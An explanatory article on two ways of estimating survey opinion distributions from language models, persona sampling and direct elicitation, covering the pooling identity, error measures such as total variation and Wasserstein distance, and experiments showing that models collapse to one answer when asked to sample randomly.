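# Sampling simulated personas or asking a language model for the opinion distribution directly

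## Two procedures for getting a spread of opinion from one model

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its training text contains the views of many people, and researchers have begun to use these models to estimate how a population would divide on a survey question, either before paying for a survey or in place of one. A survey result gives the share of people who chose each option, but a single reply from a model is usually just one answer. Researchers have two main ways to get shares from a model. In persona sampling (also called silicon sampling), the researcher asks the same question many times, each time describing a different person, or persona, for the model to answer as, and then counts the answers. In direct elicitation, the researcher asks once what percentage of the population would choose each option, and the model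 writes out the percentages.

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant for the home address of a city councillor. The address is in a public register, but the assistant declines to give it. In a nationally representative panel of adults who hear the story, 58% say the assistant was right to decline and 42% say it was not. Someone with a language model but no panel wants to estimate those two percentages.

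### Persona sampling

The work starts with a list of imaginary people whose mix matches the population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, drew 100 personas from the joint distribution of six attributes (race, sex, age, education, income and party) in a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The word "joint" matters, because drawing age and education separately would produce too many 19-year-olds with doctorates. Each persona then becomes a sentence of prompt text. Some researchers use richer material: the personas in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) are profiles of a person's answers to other survey questions. For the councillor case a prompt might run:

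> You are a 61-year-old woman from Ohio. You finished high school, drive a school bus and usually vote Republican. A user asked an AI assistant for a city councillor's home address, which is in a public register. The assistant declined. Was it right to decline? Reply with one letter. A: Yes. B: No.

The next step is to call the model, usually once per persona and question, in a fresh session each time. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints and found 66 that worked this way and 17 that requested many answers in one call (eight did both). Few of the preprints justify using separate calls. Lam, Voo and Ma infer three motives: precedent, the trouble older models had with long prompts, and the wish to keep one question from affecting the answer to the next. Their own batched version is still persona sampling, but it puts a whole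 questionnaire to one persona in a single call. A simulated respondent took about 3 seconds instead of 20, and 1,450 tokens instead of 4,000.

The researcher then has to turn the replies into data. Jang and colleagues accepted any reply that began with a valid option number, plus a few synonyms such as "strongly agree", and dropped the rest. Dropping replies doesn't skew the result if the unreadable ones are spread evenly across personas, but if the model mostly refuses to play one kind of person, that kind of person will be underrepresented. The share of option x is the number of readable replies that chose x, divided by N, the total number of readable replies. If 58 of 100 readable replies to a yes/no question are yes, the pooled distribution is 58% yes and 42% no.

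The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who had a specific problem in mind. They worked with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned from internet text, and people who write on the internet are a poor sample of voters. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, their word for a first-person persona. The model's overall vote share then blends P(V|B), the votes it gives to each kind of person, with P(B), how often each kind of person turns up in its training text. They replaced the second factor with the backstories of real participants in a nationally representative survey:

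P(V) = Σ P(V|B) × P(B in the survey), summed over all backstories B.

Suppose that half the population belongs to a group in which 70% side with the assistant, and half to a group in which 46% do. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.58. If four-fifths of a model's text came from the first group, the model would give about 65% when no persona was specified. Sampling half the personas from each group would bring the result back to 58%, but only if the model has P(V|B), the distribution of opinion within each group, right, a condition that Argyle and colleagues acknowledge.

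The wording of the prompt can also distort the spread of answers. The template in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* ends with the instruction to "predict the most likely answer for this respondent". If a hundred people each have a 58% chance of saying yes, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would return a hundred yeses. Drawing each person's answer at random with those odds would instead give roughly 58 yeses and 42 noes.

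### Direct elicitation

The second procedure needs one call:

> A user asked an AI assistant for a city councillor's home address, which is in a public register. The assistant declined. What percentage of adults in the United States would say that it was right to decline? Reply only with two numbers that sum to 100, in the form {"Yes": …, "No": …}.

If the model writes 61 and 39, those numbers are its stated distribution, which several papers call a verbalized distribution. The question can be about the whole population, as in the work of Jang and colleagues, or about one group at a time. If it is about one group at a time, the researcher then weights the groups by size.

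Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, ran both procedures on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults, for each of 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology. For the direct procedure, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, what proportion of the group would pick each point on the scale. This took one call per question and group, or 1,680 calls for each wording of the prompt. For persona sampling, they asked for the opinion of one individual "selected at random" from the group and repeated each request twenty times, for a total of 33,600 calls. These personas specified nothing beyond membership in the group. The twenty prompts for each question and group were identical, so any variation in the answers had to come from the random sampling of tokens. If the prompts had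 included different life stories, some of the variation could have come from the stories.

With the bus driver prompt, the model answers in a role. A single reply of "A" can't be wrong, because this bus driver doesn't exist and real ones disagree. Only the distribution of the hundred replies can be wrong. With the percentage prompt, the model estimates how other people would answer, so even one reply can be compared with the panel's vote to see how far off it is. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave crowd workers the same kind of task, estimating how groups such as Democrats and Republicans had answered survey questions, as a human baseline for the models.

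Direct elicitation takes less compute, but it cannot replace personas for every use. As Gong and colleagues point out, a simulated individual can answer follow-up questions, or read a political message and respond again. Simulations of many interacting agents need a separate reply from each agent, because the agent's next step depends on it. Persona answers show how many of those who backed the assistant on one case also backed it on another, which two separate percentages cannot show.

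### Methods in between

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen. A researcher with access to these probabilities can read those of the answer letters directly instead of sampling answers. This method is called option log-probabilities, since interfaces report the logarithm. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied it to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They converted the log-probability of each answer letter back into a probability, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. For example, if a model gives A a log-probability of −0.65 and B one of −0.97, their probabilities are about 0.52 and 0.38. The remaining 0.10 or so belongs to other tokens, and rescaling yields 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. The researchers left the option to refuse out of this calculation and compared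 refusals separately.

Option log-probabilities belong with sampling, although one call returns a full set of shares, as it does with a stated distribution. They give the shares that repeated runs of the same prompt would approach if the program drew only among the answer letters and left the probabilities unadjusted. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tests this on OLMo-7B, an openly released model. A hundred free-text runs per question gave almost the same distribution as the log-probabilities, at a distance of 0.034 on the Wasserstein measure explained below. The match may be looser for other models.

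The method combines easily with personas. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), each persona yields a set of option probabilities, which are averaged across personas to estimate the population's opinion. Even Argyle and colleagues, whose study later pipelines cite as their precedent, did something close to this in their section on voting. They read off the probability that the model would continue each backstory with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. For the person-by-person comparison, they then cut the values at 0.50, so 0.51 counted the same as 0.99. The method works only if the interface exposes the probabilities. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Liu, Kaneko and Chu gave this limit as one reason for using stated distributions instead.

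Listed samples are a hybrid of the two procedures. Meister and colleagues told the model to write thirty answers in a row within one call, as a string such as ABBBAABDDBACBDB, and counted the letters. The output looks like a sample, but each letter follows the earlier ones in the same text, so the model can balance the string as it goes, which it cannot do across thirty separate calls. Thirty answers also give only a coarse estimate. Even independent random draws from a population split 58/42 would put the yes share within about 9 points of 58% only two times in three.

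A researcher can also keep the personas and ask for percentages from each. In the main procedure of *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona prompt produces something like "A: 30%, B: 70%", and the researcher averages over personas. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) includes a prompt for one persona's response distribution on a four-point scale, with instructions not to treat the persona as deterministic and not to give probabilities of 0 or 1 in all but extreme cases. Some of the resulting spread therefore comes from the instructions. The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. A 70% for the bus driver could mean that she wavers, that seven in ten women like her would say no, or that the model has little evidence about her. The second reading is the useful one for a population average.

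Meister and colleagues distinguished the ways a model can express a distribution (log-probabilities, listed samples, stated percentages) and scored them on the same questions. They treated whose opinion to request, and how to specify that group, as a separate variable. Most earlier studies had used one form of output and reported the result as a property of the model.

### Models, temperature and collapse

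A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as the familiar chat assistants, is a base model trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its replies. Argyle and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that Santurkar and colleagues class as a base model, but most recent experiments, including those of Gong and colleagues, use instruction-tuned models. Success with a base model is weak evidence about how well an instruction-tuned model will do.

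Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the program draws a token. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, at 1 it uses the probabilities as the model computed them, and values above 1 bring them closer together.

Mode collapse occurs when repeated outputs concentrate on one answer, the mode, although several should appear. In the councillor case, all hundred personas would answer yes, which would give the correct majority verdict but omit the 42% who dissent.

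### Scoring the error

Total variation distance compares two sets of shares, P and Q, option by option:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, and it equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. The collapsed result of 100/0 scores ½ × (0.42 + 0.42) = 0.42 against the panel's 58/42, while the stated distribution of 61/39 scores 0.03. Methods that count a small number of answers cannot be expected to reach 0. In the data of Meister and colleagues, thirty draws from the true human distribution were on average 0.115 away from it.

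On ordered scales this measure misses something. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a public that unanimously answers "a great deal". A model that puts everything on "a fair amount" and a model that puts everything on "not at all" get the same total variation distance, though the first is nearly right. They therefore used the Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance), which multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it has to travel. Suppose that the panel had rated the assistant's decision from 1, clearly wrong, to 5, clearly right:

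| Result | Shares for 1 to 5, in % | Total variation | Wasserstein | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 10, 20, 30, 25, 15 | – | – | – |
| Ten points moved from 3 to 4 | 10, 20, 20, 35, 15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Ten points moved from 1 to 5 | 0, 20, 30, 25, 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Panel's shares in reverse order | 15, 25, 30, 20, 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Every answer a 3 | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |

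Three of these errors have the same total variation distance. The second of them moves responses from the most critical option to the most supportive, and its Wasserstein distance is four times that of the first. With only two options, the two measures are equal. Many papers divide the Wasserstein distance by its maximum, the number of options minus one, to make scales of different lengths comparable.

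The spread ratio in the last column is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio of 0 means they don't vary at all. The ratio is good for detecting mode collapse but useless as a general score, because it misses errors like the one in the reversed row, where the answers have exactly the right spread but the opinions are reversed. Gong and colleagues instead report the difference between the two standard deviations, along with the difference between the means to catch reversed opinions.

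These papers use "alignment" for measures that run in opposite directions. Santurkar and colleagues define it as 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, so higher is better, and Liu and colleagues follow them. Meister and colleagues define "distributional alignment" as the average total variation distance, so lower is better.

The same care applies to the description-sampling gap, the amount by which a model's stated distribution is more accurate than its samples. Meister and colleagues call it the knowledge-to-simulation gap and compute it as the error of the listed samples divided by the error of the stated distribution, minus 1. Errors of 0.30 and 0.24 would give a gap of 25%. Jang and colleagues call it a KNOWS/DOES split and count only calls that return a single answer as sampling. They count a list of twenty answers written in one call as a description, along with stated percentages.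 Meister and colleagues treat such a list as sampling, so the sizes of the two gaps are not comparable.

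## What probability theory implies for each procedure

### The pooling identity

The case for persona sampling rests on the formula that Argyle and colleagues used for votes, which is an identity from elementary probability. Sort the population into kinds of people. Let w be the share of the population that belongs to a given kind, and p the probability that someone of that kind answers yes. Then

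population share P = Σ w × p, summed over all kinds, where the weights w sum to 1.

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, apply it to responses of any type. They draw a persona according to the weights, then draw an answer from the model in that persona's role. Over many rounds, the share of yeses approaches the weighted average.

The identity holds however many kinds of people the population is divided into, even if there is only one kind that includes everyone, as long as the weights and probabilities are right. It therefore doesn't require detailed personas. Adding a life story to the prompt helps only if it brings the model's probabilities closer to the real ones.

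To apply the identity to a model, a researcher has to assume that the persona list has the right weights, that the model has the right probability for each persona, and that every call is an independent draw with that probability.

The error from wrong weights is proportional to how much the groups disagree. In the councillor case, suppose that 60% of the population back the assistant with probability 0.7 and the other 40% with probability 0.4. The true share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. Each percentage point of excess weight on the first group adds 0.3 points to the result, so if the groups barely differed, almost any persona list would give nearly the same result. Better weights can't correct errors from other sources. When Jang and colleagues replaced their general persona list with profiles of the people who had answered each question, the total variation distance from the survey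 was 0.484 instead of 0.459, a difference that chance could explain.

The right weights can also depend on the question. Bui and colleagues give the example of film reviews, where critics make up a larger share of reviewers for an art-house film than for an action film. A representative list of adults suits a poll of adults, but not a prediction of the letters that the councillor's case would bring in.

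The error in the pooled share is the weighted average of the errors in each group's probability. If the model is 10 points too high on a group that makes up 60% of the population and 15 points too low on the other 40%, the errors cancel. Errors in the same direction never cancel, however many kinds of people the list contains. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from 31 recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' average answers missed the human averages by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations, and on 12 of the 15 questions both models erred in the same direction. Among the real participants, 55.1% were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5.2% and 7.6% of their simulated counterparts.

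Wrong weights can't explain those gaps, because each persona is modeled on a participant whose answers are in the comparison. The gaps could arise because either of the other two assumptions is false, since one answer per persona isn't enough to estimate the probability of that answer.

Suchecki and Florès trace the assumption that each answer is a random draw to survey methodology, which treats any one answer as partly due to chance. Researchers applied this view to simulated respondents, mostly without testing it. Jang and colleagues tested it and found that many personas gave the same answer at every repetition. The harm depends on how much of the population's disagreement the draws were supposed to supply.

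### Variation within and between personas

Code a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The variance of the answers in the population is then P(1 − P), and it splits into two parts:

P(1 − P) = Σ w × p(1 − p) + Σ w × (p − P)².

The first sum is the variance within personas, the disagreement among people who fit the same description. The second is the variance between personas, which comes from the differences between one description's average answer and another's. For the councillor case:

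- Total: 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436
- Within personas: 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.222
- Between personas: 0.6 × 0.0144 + 0.4 × 0.0324 = 0.0216

About 91% of the variance lies within personas, although the two groups are 30 points apart, a wide gap for an opinion poll.

Real data look similar, even with much richer descriptions. Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict each participant's answers from the 31 attributes, including country, education, income and 21 personal values. The attributes explained 19.2% of the variance in the human answers. The regression may have missed some effects that depend on combinations of attributes, so the true within-persona part could be somewhat smaller than the remaining 80.8%.

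If each call were a draw from the right distribution, the same regression on the models' answers should give about the same two numbers. In units of human variance, the attributes explained 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, leaving only 0.255 and 0.147 unexplained. Even those remainders overstate the role of chance. Gemini ran at temperature 0, where repeated calls should return nearly identical answers, so most of its remainder is probably persona effects that the regression didn't capture. For GPT-5-mini, Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to 1,000 of the personas three times, and the variation between runs was 12% of the unexplained human variance.

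A persona's answers can vary even when the people it describes have firm opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) point out in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that real people mostly give the same answer when asked twice. A probability of 0.7 may therefore represent seven firm supporters and three firm opponents who share a description. The pooled share on one question is the same whether a draw represents one wavering person or a random member of a divided group, but the distinction matters a good deal when the researcher wants to link answers to several questions.

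### When every persona gives its likelier answer

Suppose the model has every probability exactly right but always gives the likelier answer. The 60% of personas with a 0.7 probability of yes all say yes, the 40% with a 0.4 probability all say no, and the pooled share is 0.60. The true share is 0.58, so the error is 2 points, which is smaller than the error in most polls of a hundred people.

The result is accurate by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The rule overstates support in the first group by 30 points and understates it in the second by 40, which become +18 and −16 points when weighted by group size. If the second group's probability were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the true share would rise by 8 points to 0.66, but every persona would say yes and the pooled share would rise by 40 points to 1.00.

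| | Second group at 0.4 | Second group at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pooled share if each persona gives its likelier answer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Real variance within / between personas | 0.222 / 0.0216 | 0.222 / 0.0024 |
| Simulated variance within / between personas | 0 / 0.24 | 0 / 0 |
| Real individuals whose answer the rule matches | 66% | 66% |

The spread ratio doesn't reveal the failure in the first column. The simulated variance is 0.24 and the real variance is 0.2436, so the ratio is 0.99. The variance within personas has fallen to zero, but the variance between them has grown elevenfold, which nearly offsets the loss. In the second column, both variances are zero.

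The same rule can thus make personas differ far too much or not at all, which may reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Suchecki and Florès found persona effects 2.4 to 3.2 times as large as the human ones. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found that personas built on real Turkish survey participants mostly chose the same option despite their different profiles. When he used such profiles to predict votes in a past national election, the largest party received 88.0% of the simulated vote, compared with 42.6% in the actual election. Özkan explains that the survey lacked the identity and candidate effects that decide votes, so supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had almost the same profile. A party with a modest lead among people with most profiles would then receive nearly all the simulated votes.

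Researchers who estimate shares with image or text classifiers know the problem as "classify and count". Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, illustrate it with a program that looks for solar panels in satellite images. The program correctly classifies 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of those without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of which have panels, it will count about 125, of which 98 are correct and 27 are false positives. In a city ten times the size with the same share of panels, it will count about 1,250 instead of 1,000, so the relative error doesn't shrink. Kloos and colleagues prove that, for fixed error rates, the count is unbiased at exactly one true share, which is 60% in this example.

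A simple alternative is to add up probabilities instead of verdicts, which *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) calls "probabilistic classify and count". For the councillor case this gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, the right answer. Averaging the option probabilities over personas is the same operation. It removes the need to draw answers at random, but the probabilities still have to be right. A model that puts 99% on one option gives nearly the same average as one that always picks it.

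The last row of the table shows why testing can miss this failure. Giving the more likely answer is the best way to guess what individuals will say, and it matches 66% of them in both columns. A model that drew its answers with the correct probabilities would match only about 56%, but its pooled share would be right apart from sampling error. A researcher who scores personas by how often each one agrees with its real counterpart will therefore prefer the model whose pooled share is wrong.

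### Sampling error and bias

With N independent draws, the standard error of the pooled share is √(P(1 − P)/N). For a true share of 0.58, it is 4.9 points with 100 draws and half a point with 10,000. More draws do not reduce the bias from likelier answers. With the second group at 0.6, the result is 34 points too high whether there are a hundred personas or a million.

The usual margin of error does not reveal whether the result is inaccurate. If all 100 answers are yes, the formula gives √(1 × 0/100) = 0, which looks like perfect precision. Running the same personas again would produce the same 100 yeses, so the stability of the result is not evidence that it is accurate.

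Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the true share is 0.4 and the model's simulated answers average 0.6. The confidence interval around the simulated average includes the true share while the sample is small, but becomes too narrow to include it from about 18 answers on. They therefore limit the sample size. They take questions with known human results, compute an interval from the first k simulated answers to each, and find the largest k before the intervals start to miss the human results too often. That k is the number of simulated answers to use for a new question, provided it resembles the old ones. For yes/no questions, k also estimates how many real respondents the model is worth.

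Averaging probabilities reduces the sampling error much faster than counting single answers, because only the variance between personas remains. In the councillor case, averaging the probabilities from nine randomly chosen personas would give the same standard error as counting a hundred single answers. This fits the results in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, where the error fell quickly over the first few personas and then levelled off. The remaining error is mostly bias, which more personas won't remove.

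A stated distribution has no sampling error of this kind, because it involves no respondents, real or simulated. If the model writes 61% and the panel's result is 58%, the 3-point difference is an error in the model's estimate of public opinion. Repeated calls may return 59, 61 and 63, and averaging them reduces the scatter, but the average approaches the model's usual estimate rather than 58. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that averaging within a design reduces the random effects of repetition and prompt wording, while reducing the effect of the chosen model requires averaging across designs that use different models. Even then, the models' errors have to differ, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share.

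A stated share that is b away from the truth has the same expected squared error as an estimate from P(1 − P)/b² ideal draws. In the councillor case, an error of 3 points corresponds to about 271 draws, one of 5 points to about 97, and one of 10 points to about 24. A perfect persona sampler would therefore have a lower expected error than any imperfect stated distribution once the sample was large enough, but a biased sampler might never do so. The researcher can't tell from a reply of "61%" whether it is 3 points off or 20.

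### What percentages leave out

Suppose the panel also judges a second case, in which the assistant withholds the councillor's phone number, and 58% again side with the assistant. The share of people who side with it both times could be anywhere from 16% to 58%.

Counting the simulated individuals who say yes twice gives the right figure only if their two answers are linked as they are in the real population. Suppose the same 58% of people back the assistant in both cases. If the model draws each answer in a separate call, with the correct probabilities of 0.7 for 60% of the personas and 0.4 for the rest, the share that says yes twice is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.358. The share for each question is still right, but the overlap is 22 points too low because separate draws replace the firm supporters in each group with people who decide afresh each time. If each persona always gave its likelier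 answer, 60% would say yes twice and nobody would change sides, whatever the real link was.

Both errors occur in practice. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models on real survey answers and checked their Cronbach's alpha. This measures how strongly people's answers to related questions correlate, and its maximum is 1. In one test on European Social Survey data, a model trained on one question at a time missed the human alpha by 0.363 on average. Adding a second model trained on whole questionnaires cut the error to 0.078, and accuracy on single questions stayed the same. Bang and colleagues found the opposite error in ordinary personas described by demographics, party and ideology. Across three models and three American surveys, answers to unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people.

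Cross-tabulations need the same links. A researcher can ask a model for separate percentages for the young and the old, or for the four combinations of two yes/no answers, but the separate estimates may not add up to the stated total. This soon becomes impractical because twelve yes/no questions have 4,096 combinations of answers. With individual answers, the researcher can sort the data afterwards by any recorded trait or answer. Huang, Li and Shao used such data to choose a shop's price and stock, a decision that depends on whether frequent buyers also spend more per purchase.

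Personas can also give reasons for their individual answers. A researcher can ask the simulated bus driver why she sided with the assistant and compare her explanation with those of the personas who disagreed. A model can also estimate how common each reason is, but that estimate is another stated distribution and isn't linked to individual votes. Free text from personas can pass for human writing. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 personas and real people list four words that describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 raters judged the lists. The raters thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. The study tested whether the text was believable, but a believable reason may still be much rarer among real voters than among personas.

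## Experiments in which the correct distribution is known

When simulated answers differ from a survey, the model may represent public opinion incorrectly, or it may represent it correctly but produce answers in the wrong proportions. Survey comparisons can't easily separate these explanations. Experiments with coins, dice and random numbers can, because the researcher puts the correct distribution in the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to output 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and a hundred separate calls all return 1, a wrong estimate of the distribution can't be the reason. Most of these prompts also contain no personas, so a bad persona list can't cause the error in those cases. The experiments therefore test the assumption that each call is a random draw with the right probability.

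Meister and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They told a model to simulate flipping a coin that lands heads with probability p, and varied p. They read the model's log-probabilities for the options H and T rather than counting repeated flips. The log-probabilities should have corresponded to p and 1 − p, but were far off. The results were much closer to p when the model wrote thirty flips in a row or stated the probability of heads.

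### One draw per call

Jang and colleagues measured repeated calls by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seven target distributions and calling it 200 times for each. It matched only the trivial target, which was to answer 5 every time. Told to return A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it returned A in all 200 calls. A 50/30/20 target produced roughly 98/2/1, and when five numbers should have been equally likely, one of them took 94% of the answers. Another target was to return 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o never returned 2, 3 or 4, a rule each answer can satisfy on its own, but it never returned 5 either, so it missed the even split across calls.

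GPT-4o may be biased toward the letter A, since it answered A 200 times out of 200 when the prompt gave no target. But when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages so that B had 70%, all 200 answers were B. The percentages therefore affected only which answer GPT-4o repeated. The option log-probabilities are consistent with this. The likelier letter was about 665 times as probable as the other without a target, and about 2.5 million times as probable with the 70/30 target, so the instruction to give the other letter 30% of the time made it less probable.

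Requests for random numbers failed in a similar way. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls and gave only 15 different numbers in 200 calls. It returned 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of simulated coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, it avoided that number but returned 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, returned 47 every time.

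The collapse isn't always this severe. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, returned its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. It produced 59 different numbers, while a fair generator would produce about 87 in 200 draws. On five other targets, its average total variation distance was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) also found draws that were biased but not fully collapsed. It tested four models on 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and flipped each coin 100 times in separate calls. Averaged over four ways of wording the probability, each model's error was 0.20 or 0.21 per coin. Always naming the likelier side would have given 0.25. The wording made a large difference. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had an average error of 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, but 0.12 with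 one wording that gave the probabilities of both outcomes. No single wording was best for all four models. Longer written reasoning before the flip helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help the other models.

In a larger test, reported in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to sample from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. They used a goodness-of-fit test that a truly random sample would fail about 1% of the time. Ten models failed on every distribution, and the eleventh passed only on a coin with a 70% chance of a 1. On that coin, six of the models had errors of 0.31 or 0.32, close to the 0.30 that a model would get by always returning a 1.

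In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in Google's Gemini models and in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They made 1,024 separate calls for each of several target distributions, including the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability and a normal distribution (the bell curve). Four models failed every goodness-of-fit test, with p-values below 10⁻⁴¹. A p-value is the probability that truly random draws from the target distribution would deviate from it at least this much. With a thousand draws, even a small bias can produce a tiny p-value, so these results are strong evidence that the models are biased but don't show that the bias is large.

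Another experiment in the same study shows the size of the error more clearly. The prompt told the model to guard four servers by inspecting one per call, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker who always hits the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models. The models almost never inspected one of the servers, although the prompt had explained why this would be dangerous.

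The favoured answer can depend on the order of the options. A model in the study preferred "up" when the options were listed as left, right, up, down and fire, but "left" and "right" when Gu and colleagues changed the order to up, down, left, right and fire. The same effect in an opinion poll could make a simulated majority depend on which option the questionnaire lists third.

### Ten ways of asking

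A better prompt might help if the plain request fails. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with five target distributions: the numbers 1 to 5 in equal shares, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10). Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target.

| Prompt | Average total variation distance |
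|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Reports GPT-4o's earlier results and asks it to match the target | 0.47 |
| Apologises for unclear earlier instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Gives the earlier results and the target as facts about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names mode collapse and tells GPT-4o to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
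| Asks for a silent, step-by-step mental draw | 0.43 |
| Sets out a sampling algorithm to follow in writing | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws in one call | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities in one call | 0.03 |

On these five targets, a model that always gave one of the most likely options would have an average error of 0.54. The plain request does almost as badly, and the other seven single-draw prompts improve on it only slightly. The silent mental draw has a lower average mainly because it cut the error on the fair coin from 0.475 to 0.11; on the 70/30 target, the error stayed at 0.30. Naming mode collapse in the prompt lowered the error on the 70/30 target to 0.125 but raised it on the 40/10/0/10/40 target from 0.60 to 0.78.

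The written algorithm's failure is the most informative because the algorithm is correct. GPT-4o had to write out the cumulative shares, pick a number u between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contains u. For the 70/30 target, that means A if u is at most 0.7 and B if it is higher. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but the numbers it picked averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it always answered A. On the equal-shares and 50/20/10/10/10 targets, it often didn't follow the rule, and its answer matched its u in only 37.5% and 20% of calls, respectively. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o has to choose a number at random instead of an answer, and it does this just as badly.

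In the last two rows, GPT-4o stated the probabilities, an ordinary computer program made 200 draws from them, and Jang and colleagues scored those draws. With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.04 on these five targets, so the errors of 0.03 are consistent with stated probabilities that were exactly right.

### Lists and visible earlier draws

The lists were too accurate to be random. For two of the five targets, the 200 entries from ten lists matched the target exactly. 200 random draws from five equally likely options would typically be off by about 0.06. Jang and colleagues compared the ten lists for each target and found almost the same order every time, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. For the fair coin, GPT-4o mostly alternated heads and tails. It was laying out a sequence with the right proportions, so ten lists gave hardly any more information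 than one.

A list has to be long enough to show the proportions. In a separate run on four targets, lists of one item had errors of 0.30 to 0.60, as large as those from ordinary single draws. Errors were at most 0.20 with five items and at most 0.08 with twenty. The other five model families that Jang and colleagues tested had errors of at most 0.05 with lists of twenty.

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results from lists of 1,000. The median model passed the goodness-of-fit test on only one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best model passed on 40%. Their lists were fifty times as long, and most of their distributions were continuous curves rather than a handful of options. Length itself appears to matter, since in two models that they tested at different lengths, accuracy improved at first but got worse beyond 1,000 entries. On the 70% coin, which most resembles a yes/no survey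 question, the list errors across the 11 models ranged from almost 0 to 0.16. A list of twenty or thirty answers to a multiple-choice question may well have the right proportions, but this is poor evidence that a list of a thousand simulated respondents would.

The difference between lists and single calls also explains an apparent disagreement between studies. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jia Gu, Liang Pang and others whose results suggested that leading models could approximate five simple distributions. Gu and colleagues requested 100 values in one response, so their results don't show how models behave across separate calls. A sample of 100 can also miss deviations that are obvious in 1,000.

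Researchers can also make separate calls but include earlier draws in each prompt. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier draws, it produced the digits 0 to 9 reasonably evenly, although it tended to pick a digit far from the previous one. It still failed to sample correctly from the normal distribution. When they included only the last draw, it mostly alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. Only the full history contains enough information to identify which digits are overdue.

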